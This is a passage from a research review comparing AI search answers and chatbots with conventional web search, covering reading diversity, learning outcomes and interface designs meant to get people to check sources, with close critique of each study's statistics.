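| Readers who saw something mainly about a shared topic | 36.9% | 35.1% | 55.4% |
| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.58 | 4.61 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics, whole group | 44.4 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| Share of reading on the ten most popular topics, whole group | 41.1% | 38.2% | 36.7% |

Shared consumption rose by 69%, but the AI answers accounted for 98% of that increase. When only articles are counted, slightly fewer readers saw anything mainly about a shared topic, and the average reader's range of topics did not measurably change. As a group, readers opened a somewhat wider range of articles, with fewer on the most popular topics. This widening is the firmest result on diversity because it doesn't depend on how much weight an answer is given.

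Its cause is unclear. Readers with AI answers did not search for more obscure topics, and the articles those answers cited covered topics about as popular as those in the ordinary results for the same query. However, the researchers had the lists they needed for only about a quarter of the AI group's searches.

### Whether a displayed answer counts as reading

AI answers also count as part of what people read. Someone who reads a summary of the news from Gaza has read something about Gaza, even if they never open an article. Time per search rose from 60 to 74 seconds in the AI group, which suggests that people read at least some of the answers.

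Treating an answer as equal to an article is harder to justify. Judging by the word counts, an average answer had fewer than 100 words and an average article about 1,200. Readers with AI answers received 14% more words, while the researchers' main measure of total consumption rose by 82%. If an answer counted as one-twelfth of an article, shared consumption would rise by about 7% instead of 69%. That weight is probably too low, since a good summary can give the main points of several articles in a paragraph. Lee and colleagues tried counting each answer as half an article, which still leaves an increase of about 35%.

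Their way of assigning topics to answers may also exaggerate breadth. They averaged the topics of the cited articles, so an answer that cited one article about storms and another about housing would count as half about each, even if its text discussed only storms. When they classified the text of the answers instead, the gap between the groups in the average reader's effective number of topics grew from about 1 to 4.2, perhaps because a topic model may struggle to classify a short text and spread it over many topics. The gap was in the same direction under both methods, but such a large change makes the size of the effect hard to trust.

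The finding that readers had more in common has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues compared every pair of readers within each group, scoring their similarity from 0 (no topics in common) to 1 (the same mix of topics). The average rose from 0.026 with ordinary search to 0.068 with AI answers. But a pair scored zero if either person had no measured reading, and AI answers gave some reading to many people who would otherwise have had none. Both people had measured reading in about 37% of pairs with ordinary search and 80% with AI answers. Among those pairs alone, average similarity would have risen only from about 0.070 to 0.086. Even the direction of this smaller change is uncertain, because it reversed when the researchers gave each article a single topic.

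People can read about the same topic without seeing the same facts or arguments. Lee and colleagues did not measure which viewpoints readers saw, so their results don't conflict with the evidence that leading questions produce one-sided answers.

### Political topics and prior interest

Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis after removing up to ten political topics, including national politics, immigration, abortion, gun violence, and Israel and Palestine. The main results were in the same direction, but most differences shrank. The increase in shared consumption fell from 0.469 to 0.250, so the removed topics accounted for 47% of it. Those topics also made up about half of the ordinary-search group's reading on shared topics. AI answers therefore seem to have increased political and other shared reading by roughly similar proportions.

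This comparison is rough, and it covers how much people read, not how they responded to disputed claims. Lee and colleagues did not compare readers with different levels of prior interest. The records include articles people opened before their first search, but these averaged fewer than one per person, too few to show who already followed a subject.

### What happens when people start using chatbots

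In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) used records of browsing across the whole web from the measurement company Comscore to follow 4,394 people who began using a chatbot regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. After they started, these people visited a larger number of different websites each week. The increase shrank over time but lasted several weeks. Their use of conventional search also rose at first, then declined.

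Something other than chatbots may have led people to explore more. For example, someone planning a house move may start using a chatbot and visit dozens of new websites, both because of the move. Gholami and colleagues used visits to email sites to adjust for how busy people were online, but they could not see what tasks people had. They describe the results as changes around the time of chatbot adoption, not effects of it.

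They also used a browser extension installed by 308 people, most of them recruited through Facebook ads. They measured how concentrated people's visits were using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each website's share of visits and adds the results. The index is 1 if a person makes every visit to one site, and about 0.65 if they make 77% of their visits to one site and 23% to another.

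In the five minutes after a query, the index was 0.639 for chatbots and 0.644 for searches by people who also used chatbots. Over the whole browsing session, the order reversed, with 0.634 for chatbots and 0.630 for search. Gholami and colleagues write in their introduction that traffic after chatbot queries was "systematically less concentrated", but in their abstract only that it was no more concentrated. The abstract describes differences this small better.

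Gholami and colleagues counted any outside website opened within the five minutes, whether or not the chatbot had cited it, and by that measure 70% of chatbot queries led to a visit. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, counted only visits that the browser recorded as coming from ChatGPT. In Comscore data from October 2024 to July 2025, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to such a visit, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Their method misses visits without a recorded origin, and many ChatGPT sessions involve writing or coding with no search. Still, much of the browsing that Gholami and colleagues observed was probably unrelated to the chatbot's sources.

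Shi and colleagues also show why individual and collective diversity need separate measures. When they pooled all households, visits from ChatGPT were much less concentrated than visits from Google (0.0055 against 0.0191), equivalent to traffic split equally among about 180 websites for ChatGPT and 52 for Google. Within individual households, however, visits from ChatGPT were more concentrated (0.130 against 0.077) in weeks when the household followed at least ten links from each service. Each household seems to have used ChatGPT to reach a few sites, but different households reached different ones.

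Part of this contrast comes from what people use each service for. Google sends many people to giant platforms such as Reddit, Amazon and TikTok, while a larger share of visits from ChatGPT goes to reference works, academic sites and software tools. If a programmer and a historian each open two specialist sites, they add to the variety of sites people visit collectively, even though neither reads widely.

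The early rise in searching may not last, either. Shi and colleagues found that households made about nine more conventional searches a week in the first four weeks of regular ChatGPT use. By weeks 20 to 30, they were making about 14 fewer, 39% below their earlier level. Gholami and colleagues followed people for only 12 weeks after adoption, so they may have seen the rise but missed most of the fall.

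The Post experiment was even shorter, at 38 days, and AI answers were new to the site. If readers searched more partly out of curiosity, the increase could fade. If it fell below 22%, readers would open fewer articles in total than with ordinary search, unless they also began opening more per search.

### Why a news site may differ from the open web

The Post's AI answers could cite only the newspaper's own archive, which it had already chosen and edited and which also supplied the ordinary results. An AI system on the open web also chooses among publishers, so it can cover many topics while relying on few publishers. Aral and colleagues collected 2.8 million results and found that AI search linked more often than conventional search to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to smaller ones. The text of its answers was also less varied in every subject category.

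This can be true even though visits from ChatGPT are spread more widely across sites than visits from Google, because Aral and colleagues measured which links Google displayed, while Shi and colleagues measured which sites people reached from ChatGPT. Companies also differ in the sources they choose. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that, for Chinese queries, Baidu's AI answers displayed fewer websites than Google's and relied more heavily on a few of them.

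The supply of sources can also change. According to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), since 31 August 2026 Google has let websites worldwide withdraw from its AI search features without losing their place in the ordinary results. If many withdrew, Overviews would have fewer pages to draw on. Small publishers may also struggle to keep producing material. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, while chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views. Those figures do not isolate the effect of AI.

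People also search a newspaper's website for different reasons than they search Google. With ordinary search, Post readers opened an article immediately after 53% of searches, compared with the 15% Pew found for Google pages without an Overview. Someone who searches the Post has already chosen a newspaper and often wants a story to read, so a short answer may make them want to read more, while a Google user may have wanted only the answer.

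A follow-up search on the Post's website can lead only to more Post articles, so the newspaper benefits when an answer prompts another question. On Google, a follow-up search may just produce another Overview. In the April draft by Agarwal and Sen, extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks. On searches that offered an Overview, people who could see it averaged 16 clicks over two weeks, compared with about 23.5 for people whose Overviews were hidden.

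## What people learn from AI answers compared with browsing

If people learned as much from an AI answer as from the pages behind it, opening fewer pages would do little harm. Studies comparing the two have reached different results, partly because they measure learning differently. People who researched political topics with a chatbot improved about as much at telling true statements from false ones as people who used a search engine. But people who read an AI summary about gardening wrote less substantial advice than people who had browsed.

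### Eight days with ChatGPT or Google

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to learn about nutrition and meal planning over eight days. They randomly assigned 40 people to ChatGPT and 40 to Google Search with AI Overviews switched off. Each day, participants used their tool for at least ten minutes to learn about a given subtopic, such as eating healthily while travelling, and wrote a diary entry about how they had looked for information. A final test ranged from recalling facts to judging food labels and planning three days of meals.

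The ChatGPT group scored an average of 11.62 out of 17, and the Google group scored 12.86. That gap is about half a standard deviation, but it could be due to chance. The reported *p*-value of 0.069 comes from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that ChatGPT users did worse. A two-sided test would give about 0.14. The margin of error runs from 2.9 points worse with ChatGPT to 0.4 points better.

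Only 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group finished, so the random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. If the people who disliked ChatGPT most dropped out, the results may make it look better than it is.

The clearest difference was on a question about reading a nutrition label. Before the study, 64% of the ChatGPT group and 62% of the Google group answered it correctly. Afterwards, 57% and 95% did. Some ChatGPT users complained that they never saw a real label, which Google users could easily find. The ChatGPT group also did worse on a question comparing animal and plant protein (21% against 57%). But these were two of nine exploratory tests, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

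The diaries show larger differences in how people searched:

| Share of diary entries describing this | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a narrow query | 32.65% | 3.57% |
| Browsed without a specific need | 9.18% | 44.29% |
| Filtered information by personal relevance | 43.88% | 48.57% |
| Filtered it by credibility | 0% | 30.71% |
| Filtered it by type, such as level of detail | 0% | 10.00% |
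| Checked it against another source | 3.06% | 19.29% |
| Took away a meal plan, shopping list or similar | 46.94% | 6.43% |

"Narrow" here means specific or personal, whereas in Leung and Urminsky's experiments it meant slanted towards one answer. One participant gave ChatGPT their height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each nutrient to eat, while a Google user looked up the recommended amounts for a balanced meal. ChatGPT also kept details from earlier days, so even a broad question could get a personal answer. Personal answers may be better for planning dinner, but people learn less about nutrition in general from them.

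Mittal and colleagues counted 43 instances of filtering in the ChatGPT diaries and 125 in the Google diaries. All 43 were about personal relevance, such as picking out the vegetarian meals, and Google users did this about as often. Nearly all the difference came from Google users judging credibility and choosing a type of source. This is partly because the tools display different things. Someone who picks a government health site from a page of Google results has weighed credibility, but a ChatGPT user sees only one answer.

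Checking against another source is more relevant to over-reliance, but only three ChatGPT entries described it, two of them by the same person. Three others mentioned an intention to check but no actual check. Diaries miss whatever people forget to write down, and Mittal and colleagues do not claim that these habits caused the lower scores.

### Thinner advice from the same facts

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun used far larger samples. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most of the experiments, participants looked up a topic with either a language model or a web search, then wrote advice for a friend.

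*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into the advice they wrote. Their advice was also shorter and varied less from person to person.

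In a further experiment, 1,501 evaluators rated the advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), they found advice based on language models less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search, and they were less willing to follow it.

The Google users might have come across more information. To rule this out, Melumad and Yun let 1,979 people type a single query and then gave them all the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Another experiment, on living more healthily, compared Google's ordinary results with an AI Overview. In both experiments, people who read the summaries gave thinner advice.

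Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, attributes the shallower knowledge to reduced effort. People who have to open pages, interpret them and fit them together build their own understanding, while people who read a summary skip that work. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, had similarly found that students researching a scientific question reported less mental effort with a language model but went into less depth.

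Effort may well explain the short advice, but people may have known more than they wrote. Someone who has just read a tidy list of tips may write a similar one, and may also feel that the friend could get the same list from ChatGPT. People's own reports of how much they learned don't test their knowledge either. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported more engagement with their work but scored lower than a control group when tested.

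Because the samples are large, a reliable difference may also be small. With 1,104 people in two equal groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just 0.17 standard deviations.

*The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that mostly associate the use of language models in education with moderate to large gains in achievement. This suggests that effort doesn't always matter this much for learning. But in education, a teacher may set the task and decide how students use the tool, while someone looking up how to grow tomatoes can stop reading after the first paragraph.

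### True and false statements about politics

The largest test of factual knowledge comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,147 people in the UK for the main trial in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They randomly assigned 584 to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 to search the internet without AI.

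Each participant researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. The other two served as a comparison. Before and after their research, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale. One false statement was that there is documented evidence of 5G phone networks spreading Covid-19.

Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points with chatbots and 0.08 with search. Agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 points with chatbots and 0.10 with search. Both tools therefore made people's beliefs slightly more accurate.

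These raw changes slightly favour the chatbots. The main estimate also accounts for the topics that people did not research. It measures how much research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements, in log-odds of giving a higher rating. Research widened the gap by 0.26 (margin of error 0.19 to 0.32), and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13).

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search increased knowledge to the same extent, which is a little stronger than the data allow. They had decided in advance that differences between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible. The tools could be called equivalent only if the whole margin of error fell inside that range, but it extends past both ends. Search could be better by as much as a third of the average gain, or chatbots by as much as half of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI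 Trends Report* says that knowledge rose "to almost exactly the same extent", which is true of the best estimate but leaves out this uncertainty.

The chatbot users were also slightly quicker, averaging 17.9 minutes on their research against 19.8 for search.

Some of the statements made poor test items. For example, the researchers counted as true the claim that renewables already provide 50% of the UK's energy. That figure is roughly right for electricity but much too high for energy as a whole, so a participant who learned the difference would have lost marks. Errors like this affect both groups, but they make it harder to detect a real difference between them.

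Rating a statement also requires much less than writing advice. A person can learn that reoffending costs the UK more than £18 billion a year without being able to explain why people reoffend. The findings of the political trial and the gardening experiments could therefore both be right. AI answers may teach single facts about as well as browsing does but leave people with less to say about the subject. The diary study loosely fits this explanation, since the two questions on which ChatGPT users did clearly worse required them to apply or compare what they had learned. A direct test would give the same people both kinds of task after they had researched the same topic.

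### What people remember later

If browsing builds deeper knowledge, that knowledge should also last longer. Yang, Urgo and colleagues (2025), including Capra and Arguello, tested retention in *Search+Chat*, a larger follow-up to their study of ten students. They gave 40 people, mostly undergraduates, 40 minutes to learn about osmosis and diffusion. Half had a web search engine, and half had the same search engine with a GPT-3.5 chatbot beside it. Everyone took an 18-question biology test before the session, straight afterwards and a week later.

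The researchers measured learning as normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

normalised gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has a gain of 0.5, because they made half of the improvement open to them.

| Median | Search only | Search and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Web results opened | 9.5 | 5 |
| Minutes spent on web pages | 21.4 | 13.2 |
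| Test score beforehand | 61% | 50% |
| Normalised gain straight afterwards | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Normalised gain after a week | 0.17 | 0.38 |

People with the chatbot opened about half as many pages as people using search but gained more knowledge. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance straight after the session (*p* = .067) and was further from it a week later (*p* = .208). Both groups' medians fell by 0.09 over the week, so the gap between them stayed at 0.21, although Yang and colleagues describe the later difference as less pronounced. The chance that a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would outscore one from the search group did fall slightly, from 67% to 62%. There is little sign here that people forgot more of what they had learned with a chatbot than with search.

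It is unclear whether the chatbot helped, because its users happened to start with lower scores. A person who began at 50% and had a normalised gain of 0.47 would finish at about 74%, while one who began at 61% and had a gain of 0.26 would finish at about 71%. The two groups therefore finished with similar scores. Normalised gain accounts for how much room people have to improve, but not for the tendency of unusually low scores to rise on a second test.

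People in the chatbot group still browsed the web. All but two opened at least one web result, and the typical person spent 13 minutes reading pages.

In another experiment, people remembered less from the answers they trusted more. In *The paradox of information abundance*, Constable, Rajsic and colleagues (2025) had participants enter 20 queries and read an answer to each from either ChatGPT or Google's featured snippets, without seeing which. Some queries were trivia, such as the largest city in Venezuela, and others asked how to do something, such as stand on a surfboard. Participants rated the answers and then took a surprise multiple-choice test.

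For the how-to queries, people found ChatGPT's more detailed answers more trustworthy and informative, but they recognised more of the material from Google's shorter featured snippets. Constable and colleagues suggest that fluent, detailed text can make people misjudge how much they have taken in. The extra detail may also have left less attention for each point. Both groups read ready-made answers instead of browsing, so the result is relevant to how answers should be written, but not to whether people should read them.

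Whether people remember AI-written text better or worse depends heavily on the text it is compared with. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on knowledge tests than people who read experts' blog posts or Wikipedia articles. An AI answer may be wordier than a featured snippet but easier to follow than an encyclopedia article.

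### Learning from answers that are wrong

Unlike Yazan and colleagues, none of these researchers planted errors in the AI answers. A good score therefore shows that people learned what an answer said, but not that they would have rejected an incorrect one.

Suppose an AI answer makes 20 claims, 18 of them true. A reader who checks nothing and remembers half of them ends up, on average, with nine true beliefs and one false one. Another reader spends part of the time on the sources and remembers seven true claims and no false ones. A test covering only the true claims would give the first reader the higher score, nine to seven, although only the second avoided over-reliance.

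The researchers wrote the false statements used in the political trial, so these were not chatbot errors. In separate trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to flatter users by supporting their existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen position. Neither instruction measurably changed how much people learned (a difference of 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). This is reassuring about bias, but less so about errors, because the researchers told the model to use only true information when arguing a position.

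Links to sources could protect people from errors, but only if people open them. In another experiment by Melumad and Yun, a specialised GPT model displayed live web links beside its summaries. Participants who used it still developed shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary Google results. According to Melumad, once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to look into the original sources. In the biology experiment, people did read web pages as well as chatbot answers, perhaps because they had a full search engine, 40 minutes to spend and a test afterwards.

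### Prior knowledge and disputed subjects

Only the political trial used topics that divide the public. It found no clear difference between chatbots and search, and people's political opinions shifted by similar amounts with either tool. The studies that did find differences covered gardening, nutrition and surfing. But the political trial also used a different kind of test, and all four of its topics were disputed, so we can't conclude from these results that controversy makes the tools equal.

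Researchers have studied the effect of prior knowledge even less. Mittal and colleagues recruited only people with moderate knowledge of nutrition so that nobody would start with a near-perfect or near-zero score, but this also removed most of the variation needed to study that effect. Yang and colleagues measured prior knowledge carefully but used it to calculate gains, and their groups of 20 would be too small to compare beginners with better-informed people. Luettgau and colleagues had pre-research ratings for more than a thousand people, which would be enough for a first comparison, but they don't report one.

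*Reimagining plant science training in the era of generative artificial intelligence* cites a study in which students who knew little about a topic learned less from language models than students who knew a lot. This could widen the gap between the two groups, but students who know more may also learn more from textbooks and search engines.

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) reports a result in the opposite direction, from a test of a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. The odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge were twice as high for people with moderately high political interest as for those with the highest interest, perhaps because the most interested had less left to learn. But participants estimated their own gains, and those who liked AI or often used chatbots also reported larger ones.

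## Designs meant to make people check sources

Making source links more prominent doesn't seem to be enough to get people to open them. In He and Liu's 2025 experiment, people clicked most when they had to expand a list to see the sources, and least when hovering over a citation showed a preview. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which citations were associated with less over-reliance. But in Li and Aral's work on nine public topics, links raised trust even when one of the links was bad.

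Researchers have tried designs meant to make people pay more attention. Some mark the parts of an answer that may be wrong, some prompt people to reflect while they search, and some add an assistant that asks questions instead of answering them.

### Choosing a car with an AI tool

The best-known test of marking doubtful content appears in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments run in spring 2023. The first measured how often people accepted wrong answers when nothing warned them. Its 90 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They compared pairs of SUVs for a delivery business and tried to pick the one in each pair with more cargo space relative to its length. Fifty-one used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which gave written answers without links, and the rest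 used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing.

| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice on the four easy tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice on the last task | 93% | 47% |

The last task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. The tool gave 27 people a wrong answer, and all of them missed the error and chose the wrong car. The other 24 got a right answer and chose the right car, so the 47% who chose correctly were the people the tool had answered correctly. People who used the tool rated its results as no less reliable than search engine users rated theirs.

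### Colouring the doubtful figures

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 120 people and switched to GPT-3, an older model, because GPT-3.5 did not provide the probability it assigned to each word. The tool coloured a measurement red if its probability was 50% or less. One group saw only the red marks, another also saw green marks on the more probable measurements, and a third saw no colours. Everyone did three tasks, and the model was again likely to make a mistake on the last one.

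On that task, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. The colours worked mainly by making people ask again. People made an average of 2.2 queries without colours, 3.0 with red and 3.6 with both.

Spatharioti and colleagues also looked at people in the two coloured groups who began by asking for a full comparison of the cars. Of these, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second task, where the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did on the third. The warnings therefore led people to check more often when the answer needed it, but about half still didn't follow up on the third task.

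Both groups that saw colours took longer over the last task, and the group that saw two colours was also slightly slower on the easy ones. Accuracy on the easy tasks was similar in all three groups, so the colours don't seem to have made people reject correct answers. But the model was mostly confident on those tasks, so the experiment hardly tested what people do when a correct figure is shown in red.

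The set-up also made asking again unusually useful. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last task, so anyone who asked again would probably get the right figure, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. Asking the same tool twice is also different from checking sources, and this tool provided none to check.

### When highlighting misleads

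Colouring uncertain phrases helps only if the colours mark the errors. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual phrases, notes that methods based on the consistency of a model's answers make a false claim look certain if the model repeats it every time. A reader who sees some phrases marked may also assume that somebody has checked the rest.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people who didn't work in medicine to answer eight medical questions each. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4o-mini and could check it by opening its links or searching Google. The AI's answers were wrong half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other groups saw one of three displays: doubtful words in red, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or one score for the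 whole answer.

Marking some words in red made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers. Perhaps people assumed the unmarked words were safe to trust.

The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it had 58% lower odds of opening a link than people shown no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. One participant saw no reason to verify an answer because the tool had already summarised the key information. None of the three displays measurably changed accuracy or the time people took.

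Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how often people rejected right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and recorded their answers before and after showing them advice from GPT-4o. The table covers cases where the first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
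|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% (not significant) | 62% |
| Reminder to verify the answer | 71% (not significant) | 56% (borderline) |
| Argument that hints at the answer | 58% (not significant) | 63% |

Highlighting made people reject more wrong advice, but they may also have rejected more right advice. Even a small increase in rejected right advice could matter, because most AI answers are right. Suppose 11 of every 100 answers are wrong, borrowing the share of AI Overview claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported. Highlighting would then lead people to reject about 2 more wrong answers (18% of 11) and 12 more right ones (14% of 89). Even a true fall of only about two percentage points in accepting right advice would cancel out the gain.

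This is a rough calculation. Unsupported claims aren't necessarily false, and wrong answers are probably more common among those that people initially disagree with.

The reminder, a single sentence below the advice, was the only design that significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice, and it added little time. But it did not significantly improve that balance on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, and Bo and colleagues expect that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time. Highlighting slowed people down and made them rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

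People may also want evidence even when an answer carries no warning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 participants overwhelmingly named the underlying documents as the most useful information, regardless of how certain the AI was. Those who said they relied less on the AI tended to use the documents more.

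### Prompts to reflect

Metacognitive prompts ask people to think about their own understanding. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, tested them with 40 university students, who had up to 25 minutes to research how AI is affecting education, using Perplexity. A researcher watched 20 of the students over a video call and sent prompts at suitable moments. One prompt asked what perspectives the students might be missing. Another asked whether there was anything they didn't fully understand and, if so, suggested opening the sources or asking a follow-up question.

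| | Without prompts | With prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics explored | 2.60 | 4.90 | .006 |
| Queries | 4.25 | 6.20 | .053 |
| Pursued an idea with follow-up questions | 50% | 80% | .047 |
| Sources clicked | 2.75 | 3.75 | .144 |
| Minutes spent searching | 16.3 | 18.2 | .636 |

Students with prompts explored more topics, but the increase in source clicks could be due to chance. With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real increase of one click per person. The average time differed by about two minutes, which was also not significant, but six students without prompts stopped within ten minutes, compared with one student with prompts.

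Some students ignored the prompts because they were confident in their own approach or because the prompts interrupted their thinking. When asked to summarise what they had learned, one student had Perplexity write a summary and then reworded it.

*MetaCues* automated this approach and tested it on the 146 people described earlier. Half used a chat tool built on GPT-4o with prompts beside it, and the rest used the same tool without prompts. The first prompt about sources appeared after three minutes, and others followed about every two and a half minutes, usually when the person paused. These prompts suggested opening sources to people who had not opened any and praised those who had.

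The main result concerns query divergence, which measures how widely a person's questions range in meaning. A language model turns each query into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for queries that have similar meanings. The researchers averaged each person's lists to find the centre of their queries, then calculated:

divergence = the average of (1 − the cosine of the angle between each query and the centre)

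Someone who keeps asking the same thing scores 0, and someone who asks two completely unrelated questions scores about 0.29.

Average divergence on whether students should listen to music during exams was 0.34 with prompts and 0.28 without (*p* = .045). On whether to ban social media for under-16s, it was 0.26 with prompts and 0.23 without, not a significant difference.

Divergence also tends to rise with the number of queries, even if the queries are no more varied. People researching music averaged 9.25 queries with prompts and 5.95 without. By a rough calculation from the group averages, the extra queries would raise divergence from 0.28 to about 0.30 if the similarity between queries stayed the same. This would account for at least a third of the increase.

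The prompts did not significantly increase source checking on either topic. People clicked 24% of the available sources on social media with prompts and 21% without them, and 27% on music with prompts and 23% without. Time spent outside the tool, most of it probably on sources, also rose, but not significantly. On social media, the average rose from 151 to 370 seconds, but the standard deviation was 1,104 seconds, so a few people who left the page open could have produced most of the increase.

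The prompts may have added little because the instructions had already encouraged everyone, whether or not they saw prompts, to explore the linked sources. In ordinary use, without such instructions, a prompt might make more difference, but it might also be easier to ignore.

The prompts did not measurably lengthen the sessions, which the researchers capped at 25 minutes, but they made people more confident in their final opinions. Neither study of reflective prompts planted errors or measured whether people accepted true claims, so it is unclear whether this confidence was justified or whether the prompts made anyone doubt a correct answer.

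### Why two topics cannot isolate familiarity

Participants rated the music topic as less familiar, so *MetaCues* suggests that prompts may work better when people know less. But the researchers had also deliberately chosen music as the less controversial topic. If prompts did work better there, the reason could be low familiarity, weaker opinions, or something else about the subject, such as how many different questions people can ask about it.

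It isn't clear that the prompts worked better for music. Divergence increased by 0.06 on music and 0.03 on social media. With about 36 people in each group, the difference between these increases could easily be due to chance. A significant result on one topic and a non-significant result on the other don't show that the effects differ.

### An assistant that asks questions

A third design tries to teach people how to check. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built a chat assistant, or "copilot", that would not answer the user's medical question. It asked how they would judge a source and suggested strategies such as lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sites say about it. (Bink also led the 2023 study of featured snippets.)

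The researchers registered their design and four predictions in advance. They expected the copilot to lead people to answer correctly more often, feel more confident, open more results and enter more queries. They randomly assigned 261 people to one of three search pages and gave each person one of three questions from Mayerhofer and colleagues' study, about antioxidants for subfertility, traction for back pain or melatonin for jet lag. Two of the pages had an AI Overview generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had instructed to give a wrong answer whenever someone searched for the answer directly.

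| | Links only | Links and wrong Overview | Links, wrong Overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened, among people who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Results opened, averaged over everyone | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.69 |

The last row multiplies the two above it. Bink and colleagues report no significant difference in the number of results opened, but their averages leave out people who opened none. When those people are included, copilot users opened far fewer results than people with links only, and fewer than people who saw the same wrong Overview without a copilot.

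None of the four predictions held. The researchers write that copilot users performed as well as people with links only, but the copilot users were 14 percentage points less accurate. That difference (*p* = .043) would pass the usual .05 threshold, but the researchers had set a stricter one of .0125 because they were testing four predictions. The fairer comparison is with people who had the wrong Overview but no copilot. Copilot users were 9 points more accurate than that group, but with groups of this size, the gap could easily be due to chance.

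Nearly all participants tried the copilot, and 92% of the time they used it before searching. Their conversations with it averaged about three minutes, in a study the researchers expected to take seven. They may then have had less patience for reading web pages.

Many participants wanted a quicker answer. One complained that the copilot "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results", and another told it, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others liked being made to think. Some described good checking habits to the copilot, such as looking up who runs a website, but talking about checking did not lead more people to open a result.

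Opening more results might not have helped much on these questions. People who opened at least one result were right more often (62% against 40%), but they also differed in other ways, including which search page they had. For antioxidants and traction, the right answer was no, but extracts supporting only a yes were about twice as common as extracts supporting only a no. Of people's first clicks after a query, 56.0% went to results with a yes-only extract and 1.8% to results with a no-only extract. People answered correctly 89% of the time for melatonin, where the right answer was yes, but 42% of the time for antioxidants and 33% for traction.

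The Overview was wrong whenever people searched for the answer directly, so the experiment cannot show whether the copilot would also have made them doubt a correct one. Bo and colleagues' results suggest that this is a risk. In their bean task, one group got hints that showed the steps of the AI's calculation without its final number. The share who ignored bad advice rose from 15% to 43%, but the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. People with hints also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate.

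### Matching the help to the person or the topic

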